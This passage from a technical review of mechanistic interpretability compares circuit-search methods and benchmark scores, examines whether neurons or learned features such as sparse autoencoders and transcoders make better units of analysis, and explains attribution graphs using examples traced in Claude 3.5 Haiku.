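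Each search method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, scaled so that 0 matches a model with every edge patched and 1 matches the full model. The benchmark calculates two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

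CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task strongly, even if they do it more strongly than the full model. CMD (circuit–model distance) penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the private prompts. These are the scores for the three combinations of model and task that both leading entries attempted:

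| | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CMD (lower is better)** | | | |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **CPR (higher is better)** | | | |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Stable-edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
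| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Random circuits have a CMD of 0.72 to 0.75 on these tasks. Stable-edge selection resamples the prompts and discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three EAP variants and a method that learns which edges to keep. Its CPR of 2.43 means that its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 small does, so they are a poor explanation of that model.

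No method is best on every task and model. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, stable-edge selection did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. Exact patching, which EAP approximates, did well on the name task in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen, where its CMD was 0.49. Mueller and colleagues think this may be partly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

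Very low CMD scores can also mislead, because the measure gives small circuits little weight. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they had 2% of the edges and then matched the model perfectly, its CMD would be 0.02, among the best in the table. But 2% of GPT-2 small is about 640 edges, far more than the 68 that ACDC returned on the years task.

### Parts that stand in for one another

A search that tests one part at a time can miss a head that has a backup. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two such heads, where ACDC recovered only one.

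Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow a solution from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But it does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. In a language model, this means patching a head while keeping later components at their normal values, so that they cannot compensate. On the name task in GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gives the backup name movers a larger effect than the primary ones, 0.74 against 0.14. Holding later components fixed reverses the order, with 0.60 for the backup name movers and 1.16 for the primary ones.

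There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, so the team's algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to try. It gives every head an adjustable score, draws sets of heads, favouring those with high scores, and patches all the heads in each set together. It then raises the scores of heads in sets that had large effects. The sets start large to expose joint effects, then shrink during training to separate the heads that matter from the others.

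The team compared methods on five tasks in each of three models. They measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched (removal), how much remains when everything else is patched (faithfulness), and how far the removal effect exceeds the average damage to other tasks (specificity). Their averages give small circuits more weight than CMD does:

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
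|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (2026) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely improves on exact patching. The scores in the top row are optimistic because the team picked the best settings for each task and each measure after seeing the results. Keeping later components fixed improved specificity in Qwen3-1.7B but lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B, so most of the benefit seems to come from patching heads in sets. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1 8B, it took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97, but it was slower than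 exact patching in the smaller models.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran JuntaLearner on the public prompts of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its average CMD over 12 combinations of model and task was 0.24, against 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. These circuits consist of whole components and cannot be as sparse as sets of edges, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table of competition results.

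### Searching without corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis, which ranks components without corrupted prompts. The method assumes that paraphrases of a prompt should depend on the same weights. For each of 100 examples of a task, it calculates how sensitive the task's loss is to every weight, averaged over five paraphrases. It then analyses the heads in each layer together, and each MLP layer separately. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which a set of vectors varies, picks out what the 100 examples have in common. A head ranks highly if the sensitivities in its layer are similar across the examples and the head accounts for a large share of the common directions.

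On the name task in GPT-2 small, the new method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. EAP-IG did equally well, but it needs corrupted prompts. Across the six tasks in the main comparison, the new method's rankings were about as good as those of the EAP family or better. The tests of these rankings still used corrupted prompts, and someone still has to choose the task and define its loss.

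The same calculation can compare tasks. This helps with a problem Li and Subramani found, which is that circuits share many general-purpose parts. Zhang and colleagues identified nine components, mostly in the first three layers, that contributed to all 12 tasks they studied. Restoring the directions associated with these components raised the correct answer's lead on every task. Two later heads raised it only on the two number-comparison tasks. The analysis assigned seven components to the name task alone, and six of them were in the known circuit.

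### A search procedure that transfers

All these methods start again for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead trained a neural network to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. At each step, the network receives as input which edges remain and how faithful the circuit is. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge leaving one component, or stop. Training rewards it for making the circuit smaller and penalises it heavily if faithfulness falls below a target. The 12 training behaviours were four versions each of the name task, the years task and the Python documentation task.

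Khadka then tested the network on seven behaviours it had not seen in training. Without further training, it found circuits with a faithfulness of 0.997 for gendered pronouns and 0.83 for a simple syllogism, on a scale where 1 matches the model. A short period of extra training on each new behaviour brought all seven to 0.89 or higher. The circuits were larger than ACDC's, as these counts of edges show for four of the new behaviours at a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

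| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | over 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

MechRL doesn't save computation either. A search takes about 2,500 runs of the model, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but the extra training for each behaviour takes about 40,000 more runs, and the original training took about 600,000.

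The network also receives only part of the model, because EAP-IG first reduces the graph to 3,000 edges. A simple cut-off by EAP-IG score would have dropped between 30% and 50% of the edges in the network's final circuits, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours. The network can therefore correct some of EAP-IG's mistakes, but it can't recover an edge missing from the 3,000. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges.

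### What a search can discover

An automatic search can find unknown parts of a mechanism, provided that somebody has already noticed the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues report that, in 2023, Chris Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The corrupted prompts began with "That person" instead of a name. ACDC returned a circuit in which information about the name first moves to the position of "is", where later heads read it, although one might have expected a head at the end of the sentence to attend directly to "Dave". The researchers then checked attention patterns in ordinary runs and found heads that attend from "is" to the name, and others from the end of the sentence to "is".

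In the Python documentation task, ACDC also selected a head that was missing from the main circuit researchers had found by hand, and showed how it connects to the other heads. Those researchers later found that including this head improved the circuit's performance.

In both cases, the search found where the information went, but people had to work out what the parts did. In the pronoun circuit, the node with the most incoming connections was MLP layer 7 at the position of "is". ACDC treated that layer's 3,072 neurons as a single part, so it could not show which of them carry information about gender.

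## Which parts to use: heads, neurons or learned features

A circuit search can return only the parts included in the graph, so ACDC could not find parts within MLP layer 7 in the pronoun example. A circuit may also correctly include a head without showing what it contributes to the behaviour in question, because a head can serve many behaviours, as Li and Subramani found.

Researchers who want smaller parts can use the model's own neurons or train a second model to extract features from its activations. For several years most preferred learned features because they believed neurons mix unrelated meanings. In 2026, several teams argued that this belief was mostly wrong.

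### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Each neuron computes one number, its activation $h$, and adds $h$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream. In GPT-2, $h$ comes from a single weighted sum of the stream. Many newer models multiply two such sums together:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector the layer reads, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, so the neuron is nearly off when $g^\top x$ is strongly negative. If $g^\top x$ is 4 and $u^\top x$ is −2, then $h$ is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts about $7.9w$ from the stream. On other inputs, the same neuron can add a positive multiple of $w$. Researchers therefore often study a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call them its two poles.

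Neurons are a natural choice of part because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Rotating them would therefore change the model, while rotating the residual stream would not.

Superposition would still make neurons a poor choice, because each neuron would take part in several features, and an activation of 2 could come from any of them. Early measurements seemed to confirm this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Image models provide similar evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the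 neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

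$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vectors $b$ are learned constants. Each column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A common training loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k \lVert d_k\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to represent each activation with few features. Each $f_k$ is multiplied by the length of $d_k$ because the SAE could otherwise halve the penalty, without changing its reconstruction, by halving every $f_k$ and doubling every $d_k$.

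Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and three feature directions of length 1 are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the activation with strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. But the penalty also makes the SAE consistently underestimate the feature's strength slightly. If only the third feature is active, the loss at strength $f$ is $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, training settles on 4.8 instead of 5.

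This loss does not measure whether the language model uses a feature. It rewards features that help rebuild activations while keeping few features active, which can lead to odd divisions. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature already covers them. The part of $x$ that the SAE fails to rebuild is also a problem for circuits. Researchers usually keep it as an extra node, called the error term, which may matter to the behaviour but has no interpretation.

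These errors used to be large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit of SAE features needs SAEs in several layers, which could increase the errors. *Methodological disaster zone* repeats another criticism, that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models.

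### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. The first term of its loss therefore becomes $\lVert m - \hat{m}\rVert^2$, where $m$ is the MLP's actual output. A transcoder describes a step of computation rather than the contents of the model at one place, as an SAE does, and researchers can run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLP.

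The choice between SAEs and transcoders matters for tracing connections. If SAEs describe the stream before and after an MLP, an earlier feature's effect on a later one has to pass through the MLP's neurons, so its strength varies from prompt to prompt. A transcoder feature reads the stream directly with a fixed vector $e$. If an earlier feature writes in direction $d$, the connection between them is $e^\top d$, which is the same on every prompt apart from normalisation. This is one of the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues defined.

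Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder for the only MLP layer of a very small transformer. The layer has 1,024 neurons and the transcoder has 4,096 features. They trained it on about 1.6 billion activation vectors, raising the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ steadily from 0 to 2. Several of the features still had more than one meaning.

A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output accurately while computing it differently, because it is trained to match the output and not the steps that produce it. This risk applies equally to cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Anthropic uses these to trace circuits in large models.

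### Circuits as small in neurons as in features

If each neuron mixed many unrelated concepts, a circuit made of neurons should be much larger than one made of learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". They kept the highest-scoring neurons or SAE features, replaced the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference remained. They also replaced only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

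Two changes to earlier practice let neurons match SAE features. Previous comparisons had used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output vector, which are coordinates of the stream, not neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features when the team scored parts with integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG. The team closed this remaining gap with RelP, a scoring method that treats attention weights and other nonlinear factors as constants when it calculates gradients. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Neurons also did well when the team scored them without corrupted prompts.

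Arora and colleagues then traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six groups in another model. In the chat model, suppressing the "Texas" neurons led it to name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

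This is good evidence that finding a small circuit doesn't require an SAE, but weaker evidence that neurons are easy to understand. A neuron can be essential to verb agreement and do something unrelated in other texts, and a test on verb agreement alone would not reveal that other role. The Dallas diagram also leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and people chose the other 23 partly because their descriptions made sense. Connections are even harder to understand, since the team needed about 100,000 of them to recover 80% of the model's preference on verb agreement. The team acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

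### The car and the dogs

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced superposition with a circuit from the image model InceptionV1. In that circuit, a neuron that detects cars sends its output to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and his co-authors thought the model was storing "car" across the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons could recover it.

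A later neuron could recover the information about cars by adding up the dog neurons' responses. Suppose three dog neurons each respond with 1 to their own kind of dog, and all three respond with 1 to a car. The sum is 1 for a dog and 3 for a car, so a later neuron with a threshold of 2 would detect cars. In October 2026, Cammarata reported that no later neuron in InceptionV1 combines the dog neurons' responses in this way. Without such a neuron, the circuit shows only that dog neurons use some information about cars. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

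He also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

InceptionV1's last layer was part of the original case for superposition because almost none of its neurons had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small models had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds. Superposition predicts that the smallest models should instead pack unrelated things together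 most tightly.

For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and, even more, on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalization. Watching a neuron through training is a reasonable way to establish that two of its uses are related. But someone who looks only at the finished neuron can invent a link between almost any two uses, so a count of "related" jobs needs a test that an unrelated pair would fail.

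One way to make the question more precise is to look at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what activates it, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) do in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has one job when judged by its output, because it raises the score of "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. A person could therefore understand every neuron involved and still have to work out how they combine.

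### Goodfire's tests and the replies

A month after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested its claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP layer into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

In the first test, the team kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits in which they occurred, based on what drove the neuron and what used its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but the team accept that some neurons mix meanings.

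The last tests used written descriptions of neurons, which AI agents produced by running experiments. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as broad as "sport" would score well for a neuron that responds only to goalkeepers. Two other tests of the descriptions were harder. In one, a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the description, and the team replaced the real activations with these predictions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, a model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

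inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the first result came from a single model and left out part of it. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if the loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, which have no experts, the share fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

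| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The number of neurons needed to keep all of a model's predictions nearly intact is rising, which makes it harder to read a whole model. A circuit for one behaviour needs far fewer, and Arora and colleagues used only about 200 for verb agreement.

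In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions the choice of texts and would like to see the tests repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. This objection matters most for discovery, because a description that works on ordinary web text is least certain to hold in the strange situations where a model might do something nobody has seen.

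Other researchers doubt that the result changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because people can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons compute together. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

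The evidence so far suggests that neurons are much better parts than researchers thought in 2023, and that a new learned dictionary should have to outperform them. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error term. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

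Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more because every layer shares it, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers can use neurons as the nodes of a circuit, but the connections between them will still be hard to read.

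### Which connections matter

Suppose three neurons each send a signal to one partner in a later layer, through a stream with only two dimensions. The best arrangement is for them to write in three directions 120 degrees apart. If each partner reads along its own sender's direction, the virtual weight between them is 1. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each sender also has a virtual weight of −0.5 to each of the other two partners. The circuit needs only three of these nine nonzero virtual weights. The other six are interference weights, which exist only because the stream has fewer dimensions than signals.

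Turner and colleagues looked for such weights in a small one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections among tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. In one example, the model must predict "E" after "IN" to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, but the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse.

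The team measured two properties of a weight. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse, which they estimate as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists the amount the weight adds to each token's score, $p$ is the model's probabilities, and the average runs over many texts. Suppose a weight adds 2 to one token's score and nothing to the others. If that token has a probability of 0.3, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 2² = 0.84 and the effectiveness is 0.42. If its probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only about 0.002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model have already made the token it promotes very unlikely, as happened with "utions".

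The size of a weight can also mislead. One transcoder feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. These weights were mostly irrelevant because a second path through the attention heads cancelled them. The important weights were the negative ones from spaces and other blank characters, which stop the feature from responding to the wrong token.

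The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01. But the model was still complex, with almost half of the weights in a random sample helpful on average. The team estimated that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights. That is 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better way of ranking weights would not help much, and that the next step is to find better parts.

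A more drastic solution is to train models with sparse weights from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code, then pruned each model down to the parts it needed for simple tasks with two possible completions. According to Turner and colleagues' summary, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, and larger models improved the trade-off. Drori repeated the procedure and found that some of the small, readable circuits were unfaithful to what the model computed. Gao and colleagues also tried tying a sparse model's activations to those of an ordinary model, so that researchers could study the sparse one as a readable substitute. This has the same problem as SAEs and transcoders, because the substitute may differ from the original model.

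Anthropic's researchers have mostly avoided interference weights by explaining the model's behavior on one prompt at a time rather than explaining the whole model. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, and so are the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give this as their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

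## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer through a model

An attribution graph shows which features were active while a model processed one prompt, and how much each contributed to the others and to the next token. Ameisen and colleagues developed the current method on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A researcher gives the model a prompt, picks the output token to explain and works backwards from it, without needing a corrupted prompt.

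### A substitute for the MLP layers

The work begins with training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to imitate the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

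JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{m}^{\ell} - m^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert D_i^{\ell}\rVert f_i^{\ell}\right)$$

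where $m^\ell$ is the real MLP output, $D_i^\ell$ is everything that feature $i$ writes, joined into one long vector, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature can become stronger at almost no extra cost. For strongly active features, the penalty is close to a simple count.

Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because it makes circuits much simpler. If several MLP layers in a row write the same information, one feature can represent it across all of them, whereas ordinary transcoders would need a feature in each layer. Their largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

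The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers, while the attention heads run as usual. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text, but the gap is still large. An error in one layer changes what the later layers receive, and the transcoder handles these altered inputs less well because it was trained only on activations from the original model.

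### Exact on one prompt

To get closer to the original model, the team builds a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values in the original. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP output and the transcoder's estimate of it. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

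The exact match doesn't show that the transcoder is good, because the error terms absorb whatever it fails to capture, as Shi and colleagues point out. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce an exact match, since the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output. The match also holds only if nothing is changed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to changes in their activations.

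### Nodes, edges and pruning

The graph has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, error terms and possible output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by a virtual weight:

$$E_{s\to t} = f_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^\top J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

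Here $d_s^\ell$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector the target uses to read the stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ covers every linear route between them, both directly along the stream and through the frozen attention heads.

Suppose a source feature at an earlier token has an activation of 4. A single head connects it to the target, with 60% of the head's attention on that token. With full attention, each unit of the source's activation would add 0.5 to the target's input, so the virtual weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the target's other incoming edges are 2.5 and −0.7, its total input is 3.0, and it is active if its threshold is below that. The edges always sum to the total input because the team has frozen everything nonlinear between the features. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward stops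 at them.

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings, it keeps about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". They do this by hand because no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried produced all the groupings they needed. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they put one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". That choice is defensible on this prompt, but the simplified diagrams in the published work depend a good deal on such human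 judgement.

### An acronym from input to output

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym. "DAG" is a single token, so the model has to work out all three letters before it outputs any of them.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features respond to "Digital", in different cases and contexts. The team treats them as one group because only the word's first letter matters here. Attention heads carry the information that the word begins with D to the final position, where it activates features for writing a D in the right place. The paths from the other two words work the same way for A and G. These letter features feed a feature that promotes "DAG", with "say DA_" features along the way. A group of features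 that respond to being inside an acronym also contributes, as does a group that responds to an N at the start of one. Each word's features also act on the output directly, through attention heads alone.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of each group of features in the original model by multiplying it by −1. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. "Say DA_" weakened when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

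Some of this agreement is automatic, because the team holds activations at their altered values through a range of layers, and within that range the effects must match the graph's direct edges. The team also keeps the attention patterns from the undisturbed run, so the experiment cannot show whether altering the activations would shift a head's attention. Changes in the model's final output are better evidence.

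"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Earlier studies had found signs of multi-step reasoning in language models, but in any given case the model might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also showed a shortcut that skipped the "Texas" step.

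The team labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model name things that are not capitals. In the most convincing test, the team suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model is unlikely to produce that city, so the model must use something like the state to choose the capital. When the team inserted features for places that are not US states, it sometimes had to strengthen those features to change the answer.

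Their second case was a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for sounds like "it" were active, along with features for "rabbit" and "habit". The team had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

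To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break, which shows that information there influences a word several tokens later. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model does not always plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also studies planning, using transcoders that each cover a single layer.

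The rhyming case is relevant to whether inspection tools can find new circuits. People chose the behaviour and the output token, but the graph showed a location and a mechanism they had not expected.

Nikankin and colleagues had already proposed that language models add by combining rough rules about the size and remainder of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Haiku's graph for "36+59=". One path estimates that the answer is around 92, and another works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together, the two paths produce 95.

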